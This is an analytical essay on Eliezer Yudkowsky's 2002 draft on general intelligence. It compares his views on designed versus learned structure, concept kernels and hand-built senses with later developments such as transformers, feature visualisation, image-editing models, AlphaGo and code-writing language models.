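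He also warned against treating "supersystem" as the new magic word. People are intelligent, he argued, because they have the right parts doing the right things, and a machine with many parts could still be stupid. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory predicts that simple designs will fail and any complicated design that fails can be said to have had the wrong parts. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a fairly simple design that worked.

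Minsky had made much the same complaint in a 1990 essay that rejected both symbolic AI and connectionism. He wrote that "we should take our cue from biology rather than from physics", because the brain has thousands of specialised subsystems. Connectionists, he said, were trying to build learning systems with as little structure as they could, and their networks had no adequate short-term memory and could hardly do more than one thing at a time. The bibliography of the 2002 draft doesn't list this essay. The only work it lists by Minsky alone is a 1994 article on whether robots will inherit the earth, so it gives no sign that Yudkowsky got the idea from him.

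### Generic and general

Yudkowsky thought the standard tools were popular because they are easy to start using. Someone who adds a semantic network to a program can draw it on paper and doesn't have to design a memory or a sense of sight as well. EURISKO was too complicated to rebuild quickly. So the tools that spread through the field were those that could be used on their own, whether or not they had much to do with intelligence. This was partly a guess, and a good one. It undermines the idea that a popular method must be on the right track, though a method can be both easy to pick up and powerful.

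He called neural networks and simulated evolution "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent. People can train them on any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". Roughly, this means that small changes to the program have to produce small improvements to guide training. For example, a network learning to read handwriting can become a little less wrong about a blurry 7. Guessing a password offers no such small improvements, because a guess with one wrong letter fails as completely as a guess with eight.

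In 2002 the distinction between generic and general described neural networks accurately, because the same training procedure worked on many problems but each trained network worked on only one. A bank could use the procedure to train one network to read cheques and another to spot fraud, but neither network could use what the other had learned or explain what a cheque was.

However, a procedure that isn't itself a mind might still produce one, if somebody trains a large enough network on a broad enough problem. Yudkowsky's definition also depends on the computing power available. Elsewhere in the same draft, he wrote that computing power per dollar was still doubling every eighteen months, a rate that would increase it about 10,000-fold in twenty years. He used this growth to argue that machines would overtake people, but didn't consider how it would affect the generic tools.

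### Tooby and Cosmides against the blank slate

Yudkowsky wrote that AI suffered from "blank-slate" ideas that had come from the social sciences. He took this diagnosis from Tooby and Cosmides (1992), whose *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* attacked what they called the Standard Social Science Model. By their account, social scientists note that babies everywhere are much the same but adults in different societies are very different, and infer that the differences come from culture and that the mind is a general-purpose learner which culture fills. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) still described the view they opposed in nearly the same terms, as one in which the mind's learning mechanisms are mostly general-purpose and indifferent to content.

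They objected that social scientists misunderstood how genes and environment interact in development, that evolution could not have produced a mind with no built-in content, and that such a mind could not do what people do every day.

The last objection matters most for AI, because if no blank learner could manage these tasks, a blank program couldn't either. In vision, for example, a two-metre man twenty metres away makes a retinal image the same height as a one-metre child ten metres away, so a single image can't show which one you are looking at. Tooby and Cosmides argued that people solve such problems only because the visual system has built-in assumptions that suit the world it evolved in. They made the same argument about children learning grammar. They also cited experiments in which babies of about ten weeks seemed surprised by trick displays, such as two solid objects occupying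 the same place.

Proponents of this argument were right that nobody can learn from data without assuming something. Minsky also pointed out that even a network architecture that seems neutral contains assumptions about which things count as similar. But the assumptions don't have to be very detailed, and more data can often replace them. For example, if a child stands 10 metres away and a man stands 20 metres away, walking five metres towards them doubles the height of the child's image but increases the man's by only a third. A learner that can move around can use this difference to judge distance, so it needs less built-in knowledge than one that has only a single snapshot. Similarly, a claim that children couldn't learn grammar from what they hear doesn't apply to a machine that reads thousands of times as much.

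Yudkowsky did not adopt all of evolutionary psychology. Buller (2000) summarises the field's usual argument that avoiding predators and finding a mate require very different behaviour, so each such problem should have produced its own mechanism. Yudkowsky's parts instead did jobs within the mind, much as the heart does a job within the body. He stressed that modern people recognise a vast number of things that no ancestor saw. Tooby and Cosmides themselves allowed that the mind might contain some general-purpose mechanisms alongside the specialised ones.

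They were also writing about what evolution had produced in one species, which is evidence about which designs work but doesn't rule out others. Yudkowsky made this point when he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

### What the cognitive scientists were arguing about

Psychologists and philosophers had been arguing about neural networks since the 1980s, but Yudkowsky mostly did not repeat the critics' objections.

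The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that the abilities to think related thoughts come together. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is expected if thoughts are structures built from reusable symbols, since the same parts fit together either way. A network could have both abilities, but it could equally well have only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain could be a network at the level of neurons, but they denied that this explained thinking, for which they thought symbols were essential.

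Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that people had already made many attempts to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the real point of disagreement. Yudkowsky did not share Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection. They were defending classical AI, and he thought its symbols were empty tokens.

A second argument concerned English verbs. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed", then "went" again, and the standard explanation was that they had learned a rule and were overusing it. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, offered an alternative, a network that learned to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense without anyone giving it a rule. David Rumelhart had hoped for a single process that would account for both regular and irregular cases.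 (Yudkowsky could have used this as an example of physics envy, though it is a modest case of it.)

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), a long critique of the model, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince objected to it as an account of how children learn. In a letter replying to questions about the critique, they insisted that they had never said networks couldn't learn the past tense in principle. Gary Marcus, who went to MIT to work with Pinker, was misunderstood in a similar way. He recalled in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that his results counted against one kind of network, but that whatever he said, audiences took him to be attacking all of them.

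On the other side, Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues argued in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) that genes probably fix the brain's overall architecture and the timing of its development, but seldom the detailed connections that hold knowledge. These connectionists believed that a learner starts with a good deal of structure and very little knowledge, so they too rejected the blank slate.

Neither side won the argument over verbs outright. Years later, McClelland and Patterson still defended the connectionist account against a view of language that they traced from Noam Chomsky through Fodor and Pylyshyn to Pinker. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, but thought the network had turned researchers' attention towards the statistical patterns in language.

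The 2002 draft cites none of this. Its bibliography has no entry for Fodor, Pinker, Marcus, Elman, Rumelhart or McClelland, and the one Pylyshyn paper it lists is about mental images. Tooby and Cosmides provide an indirect link, since they cite Pinker and Prince as evidence that unspecialised mechanisms can't learn language. Yudkowsky may have read more than he cited, but nothing in the draft justifies calling him a follower of these critics.

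A language model that gets every past tense right doesn't refute Pinker and Prince, because they were writing about children. Present systems test Yudkowsky's claims much more directly, because he was writing about how to build a mind.

### Who has to supply the complexity?

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because a finished mind is complex, someone must design that complexity. An adult mind could be enormously complicated even if the newborn brain was fairly simple, and a fairly simple program could become just as complicated after training.

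Evolution is a simple process with complicated results. Tooby and Cosmides describe natural selection as an inevitable by-product of reproduction, inheritance and mutation, yet it produced the eye. Yudkowsky knew this. He could answer that evolution took billions of years, which programmers don't have. But that changes the question to how much computing power it takes to learn a mind, and pointing out that minds are complicated doesn't answer it.

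The draft provides a basis for this objection. Yudkowsky first wrote that in people, parts such as the visual system get their complexity from the genes. He then corrected himself, writing that they get it from an initial pattern of cells, a procedure by which the cells wire themselves up, and exposure to regular features of the environment. He added in a footnote that these features are so reliable that one can count them as part of the genetic design. He wrote that the equivalent in an AI is complexity that programmers know in advance and specify directly.

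That footnote obscures the problem. Yudkowsky himself says that a growing brain gets some of its structure from a world that reliably contains edges, shadows and moving objects. Programmers could rely on the world in the same way, by writing a self-wiring procedure and showing it many pictures. Yudkowsky instead wanted them to write the finished visual system. He preferred human-designed parts because he wanted an AI that could understand itself, but that goal isn't evidence that learned parts wouldn't work.

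Jacob Cannell later argued the opposite on LessWrong, the site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) traced the site's view of the mind to Tooby and Cosmides and argued that the evidence now weighed against it. He held that the brain starts with a powerful learning procedure, a rough layout, some basic drives and a small library of simple circuits, and learns nearly everything else.

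One of his arguments is that the genome can hold only a limited amount of information. It has about 3 billion letters of up to two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky put the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at a hundred trillion per brain. The genome therefore has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, even if it describes nothing else. The genes can't list the connections one by one, so they must contain rules for building similar circuits repeatedly. Cannell added that evolution finds simple solutions far more easily than complicated ones.

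This rules out the genes specifying all of the brain's detailed wiring, but leaves plenty of room for them to specify a supersystem. If only 1% of the genome described the brain's layout, that would still be 7.5 megabytes, or a couple of hundred thousand lines of code.

Cannell also relied on experiments. In a study published in 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed the line and edge detectors typical of the visual system, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in areas that sighted people use for vision.

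A reader replied that the specialised areas of the brain are in much the same places in everyone, and even in different species. Damage to one area can leave someone permanently unable to recognise faces, and a foal can run within hours of birth. Cannell answered that an area may take on a job because of which nerves reach it, that people often recover from brain damage with retraining, and that animals like horses rely more on ready-made circuits in the brainstem. Another reader pointed out that the experiments mostly swap one sense for another, and asked whether anyone had made a piece of cortex do something drastically different. Cannell only vaguely remembered something similar.

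Cannell made the better case about the senses, though he conceded that the brain isn't a pure universal learner. His strongest evidence came from machines. Networks with little built-in knowledge had begun to outperform other methods at image and speech recognition, which suggested to him that the ideal amount of such knowledge was "just a little".

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), generalised the point in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He reviewed work on chess, Go, speech and vision, and concluded that methods that take advantage of growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton agreed with Yudkowsky that the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated. He inferred that programmers should stop trying to write those contents and build only the methods that can discover them.

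### The argument and present systems

Present systems are a fair test of the 2002 argument. A single trained network can now translate a contract, debug a large program, prove a new theorem, and explain each of these to a beginner. A generic method has produced something general, which the argument gave no reason to expect.

Some researchers still consider deep neural networks a poor basis for general intelligence. Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, based this view on the limitations of three families of models, while granting that deep networks underlie nearly all current AI. Such objections quickly become outdated, because newer networks keep overcoming the limitations of older ones. Even a network that fell well short of a human mind could be far more general than the networks that read cheques in 2002.

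The designed core of a language model is small. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which repeats one kind of block dozens of times. In each block, a step called attention adds information from earlier words to each word, and then a simple network processes each word separately. A good programmer can write a working version in a few hundred lines. Training then sets billions of weights, or hundreds of billions in large models.

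A small amount of design can make learning much easier without replacing it. Take a network for recognising pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. If every one of the 10,000 pixels connects to every one of 10,000 units in the next layer, that layer has 100 million weights to learn. In a convolutional network, each unit connects only to a small patch, say 5 by 5 pixels, and all the units share the same 25 weights, so the layer has only those 25 to learn. This design builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same in any corner of the picture. Brains don't share weights in this way, and one of Cannell's critics mentioned the trick as a reason to doubt that deep learning reveals much about the brain. Cannell agreed that it was unbiological, but replied that such networks work without it too, though they may need more data or better training.

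Attention is a better example for Yudkowsky's side. Minsky had complained that networks lacked the architecture for an adequate short-term memory, and attention gives them something like one. People had to invent it, and making the older networks bigger might not have been enough. Companies also train their models in stages, first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, then to earn rewards for answers that people like or that a program can check. They give the finished model a search engine, a place to run code, and files for its notes. Someone had to think of each of these, so the idea that success came from one simple principle plus computing power is also wrong.

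A language model with a search engine is not much like the supersystem Yudkowsky described in 2002. A part is vital in the way a heart is if removing it stops the whole system, and removing the search engine only makes the model less useful. The model would hardly work without attention, but attention is a general way of moving information around, not a specialised faculty such as memory for faces. The specialised parts mostly form during training. For example, researchers have found units inside language models, which nobody designed, that search for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. A trained network may well be a supersystem in Yudkowsky's sense, with many interdependent parts, but if so, it acquired that structure through training.

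Yudkowsky said that none of the standard tools needed a store of complexity to begin with. That was true of the algorithms, but the networks that became general learned from trillions of words of text written by people. He was right that a mind's complexity has to come from somewhere, and much of the networks' complexity came, through that text, from the evolved minds that he wanted programmers to study.

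## What was to be programmed and what was to be learned in Yudkowsky's 2002 design

In Yudkowsky's 2002 draft, programmers write the machine's senses and the processes that form concepts, and the machine learns almost everything it knows about the world. He thought that entering such knowledge by hand was one of the worst mistakes an AI project could make. Although learning is central to the design, neural networks and the other standard learning methods have hardly any part in it.

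### Five levels, from code to deliberation

Each level rests on the one below it:

| Level | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Functions and data structures | Programmers write it |
| Modalities | Senses, each a stack of feature detectors | Programmers write them |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns, such as "red" or "butterfly" | The AI learns them |
| Thoughts | One-off combinations of concepts, much like sentences | The AI invents them as needed |
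| Deliberation | Trains of thought that explain, predict, plan or design | It develops out of the thoughts |

Yudkowsky asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid-shaped bulb with smooth edges. He had learned the concepts "triangular" and "light bulb" long before, but combining them was a new thought. When the picture appeared in his visual modality, he noticed two conflicts. A flat triangle doesn't fit a solid bulb, so it became a pyramid, and sharp glass cuts people, so the edges became round. He estimated that all this took less than a second. He offered the example as an illustration, not as evidence, but it shows what he wanted concepts to do. A classical program could store a token LIGHTBULB with a link to GLASS, but it couldn't use that token to picture a bulb in a new shape.

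The table describes what a mind contains, but programmers still have to write the machinery that produces the learned and invented parts. For example, programmers write the process that compares whatever the AI is looking at with its stored concepts and suggests thoughts of the form "X is a Y!", but the AI has to learn which things are Ys. Deliberation also needs programmed support. If the AI wonders why X is a Y and finds no answer, it should be able to note the puzzle and think about something else, and Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed reasoning procedure could do this.

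In a modality, the lowest detectors respond to simple features such as edges, and higher ones combine these into surfaces and objects. The design also needs feature controllers, which work in the opposite direction, turning a high-level change such as "make it round" into changes in the picture. Yudkowsky mentioned, as possible evidence for controllers in the brain, that in cats about a million nerve fibres run from a relay station behind the eyes to the visual cortex, while about ten million run back. He acknowledged that neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for the returning fibres. Ben Houston, a student of cognitive science who commented on the draft that April, replied that quite a few papers linked them to controlling image contrast.

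Yudkowsky thought that senses suited hand-written code because they come closest to being hardwired in the brain and process information in clear stages. For a young AI he proposed simpler senses than human vision: one for billiard balls, one for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and one for program code, in order of difficulty. Each would receive the exact state of a small simulated world, whereas most of the processing in human vision goes into working out which objects produced the light that reached the eye. He saw little point in scrambling the data and then writing code to unscramble it.

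That is true if a programmer does both jobs. But Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that had to learn to reconstruct its environment "might produce interesting complexity as a result". He set the idea aside because he was thinking about what programmers would write. It proved very productive later, when companies trained language models in a similar way, by making them predict the hidden next word of a text.

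### The second-worst error

Yudkowsky thought the worst error in AI was to build a high level of the mind without the levels beneath it. He illustrated this with an early version of his parable about artificial addition, in which a team types in arithmetic one fact at a time, such as "two plus two is four". A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, so a complete list of sums for pairs of these numbers would need about 18 billion billion entries. A circuit that works on individual bits needs only one small rule, repeated for each column. He admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair and did not prove that real AI projects had failed for this reason.

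The "second-worst error" is failing to distinguish what people can hardwire from what the machine must learn. Evolution gave people circuits for edges, shading and motion but almost no knowledge of butterflies. Someone who has seen one butterfly can recognise the next because the visual system forms a category. An engineer who types in a BUTTERFLY token and links it to WINGS makes both errors. Yudkowsky expected that even a careful butterfly recogniser, written by a programmer who understood the levels, would be poorer than a learned concept. A learned concept is connected to memories of butterflies, overlaps with other concepts such as fluttering, and can combine with "blue" to produce a picture of a blue butterfly.

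He also thought that ready-made knowledge would suffer from "opacity", because the AI might be unable to modify it. He had the opposite complaint about neural networks, which was that people can't read what the machine has learned. He proposed letting the AI create its own content, because "what the AI creates, the AI can use and improve". A trained network partly meets this requirement, since further training can modify what it learned earlier, but the network can't rearrange its own weights on purpose.

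The draft's longest example is the concept "five". Suppose that programmers write a routine that counts billiard balls. The AI can then recognise five balls immediately, but it can't count five groups of balls, or five of its own thoughts, unless the programmers anticipated those cases as well. Yudkowsky preferred a slower, learned procedure:

1. Remember an earlier example of five things.
2. Pair each of them with one thing in the new group.
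3. Check that nothing is left over on either side.

This works for anything the AI can pair up, and small changes to it produce useful new concepts. If the AI permits leftovers in the new group, the test becomes "five or more", and if it permits them in the remembered example, the test becomes "five or fewer". (Yudkowsky has these two the wrong way round.)

The AI would learn such concepts from a series of small puzzles, each a little harder than the last. In one version, it passes after choosing the right option ten times in a row, which would happen by luck only once in 1,024 attempts even with only two options. Yudkowsky saw that it might pass for the wrong reason. If it takes a fixed time to process each ball, it might learn "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand" instead of "five". He pointed out that psychologists had similarly thought babies were recognising small numbers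 when they were responding to the total length of the outlines. Machine learning researchers have often met this problem since. In 2018, for instance, a team found that a network trained to spot pneumonia in X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

Yudkowsky called programs that merely "learn" (his quotation marks) in one subject with a ready-made algorithm tool-level AI, and he thought they were highly overrated as a step towards anything better. He wanted a system that kept forming concepts and used old ones to build new ones. This is a fair description of what the machine learning of 2002 lacked.

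Yudkowsky's distinction between what is wired in and what is learned is good, but he left too much to programmers. He was right that nobody should type in knowledge of butterflies. However, he assumed that people would have to write the layers of feature detectors beneath the concept of a butterfly. In 1998, LeNet-5, a network that read handwritten digits, was already learning its own feature detectors.

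### "Crystalline" code

If a machine has to learn so much, it helps to build it from something easy to adjust. Yudkowsky called most human-written code "crystalline" because it consists of long chains of interdependent steps, in which a single fault can stop the whole program.

Yudkowsky used fitness landscapes to describe how neural networks and ordinary code differ in their response to small changes. Height on a landscape represents how well a version of the program works. Networks have smooth landscapes, so a learner can climb by small steps. For example, if a unit in a network adds up 1,000 inputs of about equal size, losing one changes the total by only about 0.1 per cent. A small change to ordinary code can have a much larger effect. In a program that sorts names by comparing two at a time, changing one "less than" to "greater than" reverses the whole list. Because a nearly correct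 version of ordinary code usually works no better than a hopeless one, a learner gets little guidance from small changes.

Yudkowsky thought evolution explained the smoothness of brains. Every living thing descends from a very long line of ancestors that survived random changes to their genes, so designs that break at the slightest change have died out. A program instead begins as a goal in a programmer's head, which the programmer translates into code. The programmer's thinking tolerates small changes, because someone who had thought about the task a little differently would probably have written a program that worked about as well, but the finished code has lost that tolerance.

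Yudkowsky concluded that networks, "even nonbiological connectionist networks", are easier to train than human-written code. He also wrote that networks of living neurons naturally complete partial patterns, recognise similar or recurring ones, sort things into clusters, and get better at problems that keep coming up, all in parallel. Computer chips are better at exact copying, precise arithmetic, long sequences of steps and recording what they have done.

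Yudkowsky conceded a lot here, given that he had called neural networks a last resort. Most of the first list describes what a learner needs. Yet he did not propose to build the AI out of networks. He expected programmers to "port" each mental process to ordinary code and add error tolerance as one more design feature. He also thought that learned concepts would tolerate errors because the AI would abstract them from messy experience. But smoothness doesn't require living neurons or special chips, since the weights of a network simulated on crystalline hardware are still easy to adjust.

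Cost was a more serious problem. A brain might recall a memory by comparing the present scene with everything in storage at once. No cluster of computers in 2002 could afford that. Yudkowsky suggested taking advantage of the chips' speed at long sequences of steps by computing a short code for each memory, in such a way that similar memories get the same code. The AI would then search only among memories with matching codes. It might miss connections that are obvious to people, but it could perhaps compensate with longer chains of reasoning. (Computer scientists had published a method of this kind in 1998, called locality-sensitive hashing, and people still use it to search large collections.)

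Houston was more optimistic about parallel computing. He replied that it is difficult and expensive in general but can be cheap once you have settled on a particular algorithm, and that drug designers already had special machines for under a million dollars that did trillions of calculations a second. Neural networks turned out to suit this approach very well, because they mostly need to multiply large tables of numbers, and graphics chips made for video games can do thousands of those multiplications at once. The hardware obstacle Yudkowsky described was real, but it became much smaller within about ten years.

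### Turning a lemon red

The draft's most detailed discussion of neural networks is about the word "red". In this design, the AI can test whether something satisfies a concept, and it can also impose the concept on a mental image, changing the image until it fits. Yudkowsky agreed that a neural network could easily learn the test. Programmers would show it examples of red and non-red things, and it would learn to respond to the right region of colours. He thought it would probably learn faster than an evolved program.

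Imposing "red" is harder. Someone who imagines a red lemon sees a lemon with its usual shape, shadows and dimpled skin. Suppose that a network has the job of changing the picture, and that its score is how strongly the red detector responds to the result. The network could do at least three things:

- Change the colour of the lemon's surface and leave everything else alone.
- Paint every point inside the outline the same bright red.
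- Throw the lemon away and fetch a picture of some other red object.

All three satisfy "red", and the flat red patch is likely to score higher than the red lemon. So there is an obvious way to train a network to detect red but, in Yudkowsky's words, "no equally obvious teaching procedure" for imposing it. He accepted that a network might learn to make the smallest change that works, but he was not sure this was the right rule and strongly doubted that human brains form concepts that way.

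This is a good argument about the choice of training signal, but it doesn't show that a network couldn't learn to recolour a lemon if somebody found a better one.

### A concept as a centre and a spread

Yudkowsky suspected that the two uses of a concept share one pattern, the concept kernel, which the AI produces by transforming its experiences. The AI tests an image by running the kernel against the detectors, and changes an image by running it against the controllers. In his simplest example, the AI plays a game in which it must find the objects that open a lock. The hidden rule is that red objects are keys, and the AI has learned it when it picks a key on the first try five times in a row.

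The following numbers are invented. Write each colour as three numbers from 0 to 100, for the amounts of red, green and blue, and suppose that these five objects have opened the lock:

(84, 20, 20), (76, 20, 12), (80, 22, 14), (80, 18, 18), (80, 20, 16)

Averaging each column gives the centre, (80, 20, 16). The squared distances of the five colours from the centre are 32, 32, 8, 8 and 0. Their average is 16, so the spread, or typical distance from the centre, is √16 = 4. If the spread for all the objects in the game is 45, the keys form a very tight cluster, and the AI can store this centre and spread as its kernel for "red".

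To test a new object, the AI measures how far its colour is from the centre. An object with the colour (82, 24, 20) is √(2² + 4² + 4²) = 6 away, or 1.5 spreads, so it is fairly red. A lemon with the colour (90, 80, 16) is √(10² + 60² + 0²) ≈ 61 away, or about 15 spreads, so it is not red.

To impose "red" on the lemon, the AI loads the centre into the controller for colour. Suppose half of the lemon is in shadow and reflects half as much light, so the picture has (90, 80, 16) on the bright side and (45, 40, 8) on the dark side. If the modality represents this as one surface colour under two amounts of light, it can replace the surface colour and keep the light. The result is (80, 20, 16) and (40, 10, 8), a red lemon with its shadow intact. If the AI instead sets every point to the centre, both sides become (80, 20, 16) and the lemon becomes a uniform red patch.

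These numbers also show why the obvious training signal fails. The dark side of the red lemon is √(40² + 10² + 8²) = 42 from the centre, or more than 10 spreads. A detector that measures each point's distance from the centre gives the flat patch a perfect score and rejects half of the proper red lemon.

The kernel consists of a mean and something very like a standard deviation, so Yudkowsky replaced the standard learning methods he rejected for this job with a simpler one. He presented it only as an example and listed its limits. It can't find a relation between two features when neither forms a cluster by itself. If the keys are squares of all sizes, neither their heights nor their widths cluster, and the AI would not detect that the two are equal. A small neural network could learn that rule. He expected a good design to have several ways to form concepts, but this is the only one he worked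 out in any detail for learning a kernel from examples.

The kernel is simple because the modality handles the difficult task of separating the colour of a surface from the light falling on it. Yudkowsky wrote that nearly all the complexity of "red" lies in the modality. He took his explanation of how human vision performs this task from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Natural surfaces differ in roughly five to seven independent ways, so three kinds of colour receptor are too few to tell them all apart. But 622 measurements of daylight, taken in all kinds of weather and at different times of day, showed that natural light varies in only three ways. Three receptors are therefore just enough to cancel out changes in the light, so that an apple looks the same colour at noon and at sunset.

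Yudkowsky concluded that a sense should recognise a thing as the same even when the raw data have changed. This is good advice, but he intended programmers to work out how to do it for every sense.

### Running a detector backwards

Researchers later tried something very close to the training signal that Yudkowsky had warned about. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes how to get a picture out of a network that classifies photographs. Choose a class, such as "fox", and freeze the network's weights. Then start with a blank image and adjust its pixels in small steps to increase this quantity:

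(score for "fox") − λ × (sum of the squared pixel values)

λ sets the size of the penalty for extreme pixels. The pictures this method produces typically contain recognisable pieces of the class, often repeated, but they don't look like photographs. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) calls such an image a "superstimulus" because it activates the detector more strongly than any real fox would. So Yudkowsky was right that the highest-scoring picture isn't the one you want.

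The same experiments also weaken Yudkowsky's argument that modalities needed controllers to reverse their detectors. He thought a network trained to detect something would be of little help in imposing it. But backpropagation already runs from output to input, and if it changes the image instead of the weights, the detector acts as its own controller. Linden and Kindermann had described this for small networks in 1989, so Yudkowsky could have found an example of reversible features in the method he was setting aside.

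The pictures improved when people limited the search to plausible images. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), a second network draws the picture, and the search adjusts only that network's input, so it can reach only images that network can draw. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produces varied and quite attractive pictures without training an image generator. It uses three versions of CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. The wrong pictures still score highly unless each shortcut is blocked, so the method has to subtract 0.3 times the match with "Optical Character Recognition", to discourage writing in the picture, and 0.3 times the match with "multiple exposure", to discourage overlapping images.

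In 2025 people were using the plain method mainly to inspect networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), for example, uses it to find out what individual units respond to. Most programs that make pictures instead use a network trained to remove noise that has been added to real images. The network can then start from pure noise and produce a new image that fits a description. Because the correct answer during training is always a real picture, the training doesn't favor a flat red patch.

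### Red lemons in 2025 and 2026

Image-editing models can now recolour a lemon on request. Many of them learned from pairs of pictures showing an image before and after an edit. InstructPix2Pix, a model from 2022, used more than 400,000 such pairs, which other models had generated. Training on pairs like these is the teaching procedure that Yudkowsky could not see, because with enough examples of good edits, nobody has to define a good red lemon.

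Recent papers still describe the problem in nearly his terms. *Training-Free Text-Guided Color Editing with Multi-Modal Diffusion Transformer* (2025) defines the task as changing the colour of chosen objects or lights while keeping the shapes, viewpoint and materials fixed. An edit to an object may alter only its albedo, the colour of the surface apart from the light on it. To do this, the program has to work out the hidden properties of the scene for itself. A trained network therefore has to separate surface from light, a task Yudkowsky assigned to the modality.

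*TexEditor* (2026) trains a model to change an object's surface and has to prevent two of the cheats on Yudkowsky's list. It starts with training pairs made in Blender, a program for making three-dimensional scenes. Each pair has the same objects in the same places, and only the surface changes. It then trains the model on real scenes, with a reward for following the instruction and a penalty, based on edge detectors, for any change of shape. Without the penalty, the model tends to generate the object afresh, which is much like fetching some other red object from memory. The penalty would also apply to a flat patch, because the patch would erase the edges inside the object's outline.

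*Color Bind* (2025) describes another method that is close to a concept kernel. It measures how far an object's average colour is from an exact target colour, then adjusts the unfinished picture to reduce the difference. Because it compares only the average, the object can keep its light and dark areas. The target corresponds to the kernel's centre, but the knowledge of what a lemon looks like comes from a large trained network.

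Yudkowsky identified a real difficulty that researchers took a long time to deal with. He was wrong to suspect that the solution would need a special representation for concepts. Better examples and more careful penalties helped instead, although people still find it useful to specify explicitly what a network must not change, as with the edge detectors in *TexEditor*.

### Go without a hand-built sense

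Yudkowsky ranked a sense for Go between the senses for billiards and code in difficulty. He did not specify its features, but programmers would have written several layers of them on top of the positions of the stones. He intended the board as a place for a young AI to practise forming concepts, not as a way to build a strong Go player.

The best Go programs of 2002 relied heavily on hand-written knowledge and lost to good amateurs. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its networks had learned from human games and from playing against themselves, but they still received some features chosen by people, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero dropped these features and took as input only the stones on the board over the last eight positions and whose turn it was. After three days of playing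 against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

AlphaGo Zero's makers gave it the rules of Go, a method of searching through possible moves, and a convolutional network. They did not program the intermediate features that the network used to get from the positions of the stones to a judgement of who was winning. When researchers later examined AlphaZero, a successor that also played chess, they found that its inner layers represented many ideas that human players use, such as threats to the king. The network had formed something like Yudkowsky's stack of features through training.

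Hand-written features can still reduce the computing power a program needs. KataGo, a free Go program from 2019, brought some of them back and also trained its network to predict who would own each point at the end of the game. With these and other improvements, it needed about a fiftieth as much computing power as comparable programs.

In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones. KataGo fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. Amateurs have learned to win in the same way, and in 2024 new attacks still defeated versions trained to resist such attacks. People see a ring of connected stones as a group like any other. Yudkowsky wanted a modality to recognise the same kind of thing in an unusual shape, and the network had learned to do this for most shapes but not all.

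In ordinary play, no human professional in 2025 or 2026 had a realistic chance of beating the best of these programs, and many professionals train with them. The programs show that a machine can master Go without a hand-built sense. Their success doesn't settle whether such a sense would help a general mind learn concepts like "five", because they only play Go.

### A sense organ for code

Yudkowsky cared most about the sense for code, because a seed AI would use it to understand itself. In June 1999 he wrote that AIs don't need artificial environments, since they are already native to one richer than any that people have seen. He wanted to do for programs what Marr had done for vision, and wrote, "we need 2.5D code". By 2002 he had changed his mind about where to start and put code last, after billiards and Go. *Sensory modality for code*, a later forum post trying to work out what the idea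 means, instead describes code as a fairly simple environment compared with what people handle by sight and hearing.

In May 2000 Yudkowsky explained that the "codic cortex" would see code, not write it. A human programmer reads line by line and soon loses track of how the lines fit together, but an AI with this sense would take in as much code at once as its working memory could hold. It might notice, the way an eye notices an edge, that a program uses a pointer (the address of some data) without checking that it points to anything. To build this perception, he suggested running each line on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, and recording what it did.

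The day before, Billy Brown, another list member, had tried to explain the idea in more practical terms. He imagined adding specialised tools to the AI one at a time, such as a converter for machine code, a library of code generators and a system that evolves small programs. At first the AI would write code like a person, and by the end it would write incomprehensible machine code far faster.

In the 2002 draft, Yudkowsky proposed a test in which the AI should see two different-looking programs as the same piece of code, just as people see the same chess pawn when it tilts. Both programs compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it, but one calls itself and the other uses a loop. He also warned against a sense for code that works equally well on every possible program. Human vision is good only with the kinds of scene that actually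 occur, and he thought a sense for code should be selective in the same way.

The language models that learned to write programs have no such sense. They read code as they read English, as a string of text fragments. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called Codex on a large amount of public code, and it solved 29% of a set of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt. OpenAI's main change for code was to add fragments that stand for runs of spaces, so that indented programs took up less room. Other researchers had built the grammatical structure of programs into their networks, with some success, but plain text and much more data worked better. By 2025 such models could find and fix faults in large projects, and by 2026 they could carry out long programming jobs with little help.

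Current models also do well at Yudkowsky's test, correctly identifying the two Fibonacci programs as equivalent. In 2002 he thought the AI of the time could not work out unaided what two versions of a stack (a store that returns the newest item first) have in common when one uses a list and the other an array. Current models answer this question routinely. It is hard to say whether they perceive the similarity or reason it out, but their training was selective in the way he recommended, because they learned from programs that people had written for a purpose and not from random code.

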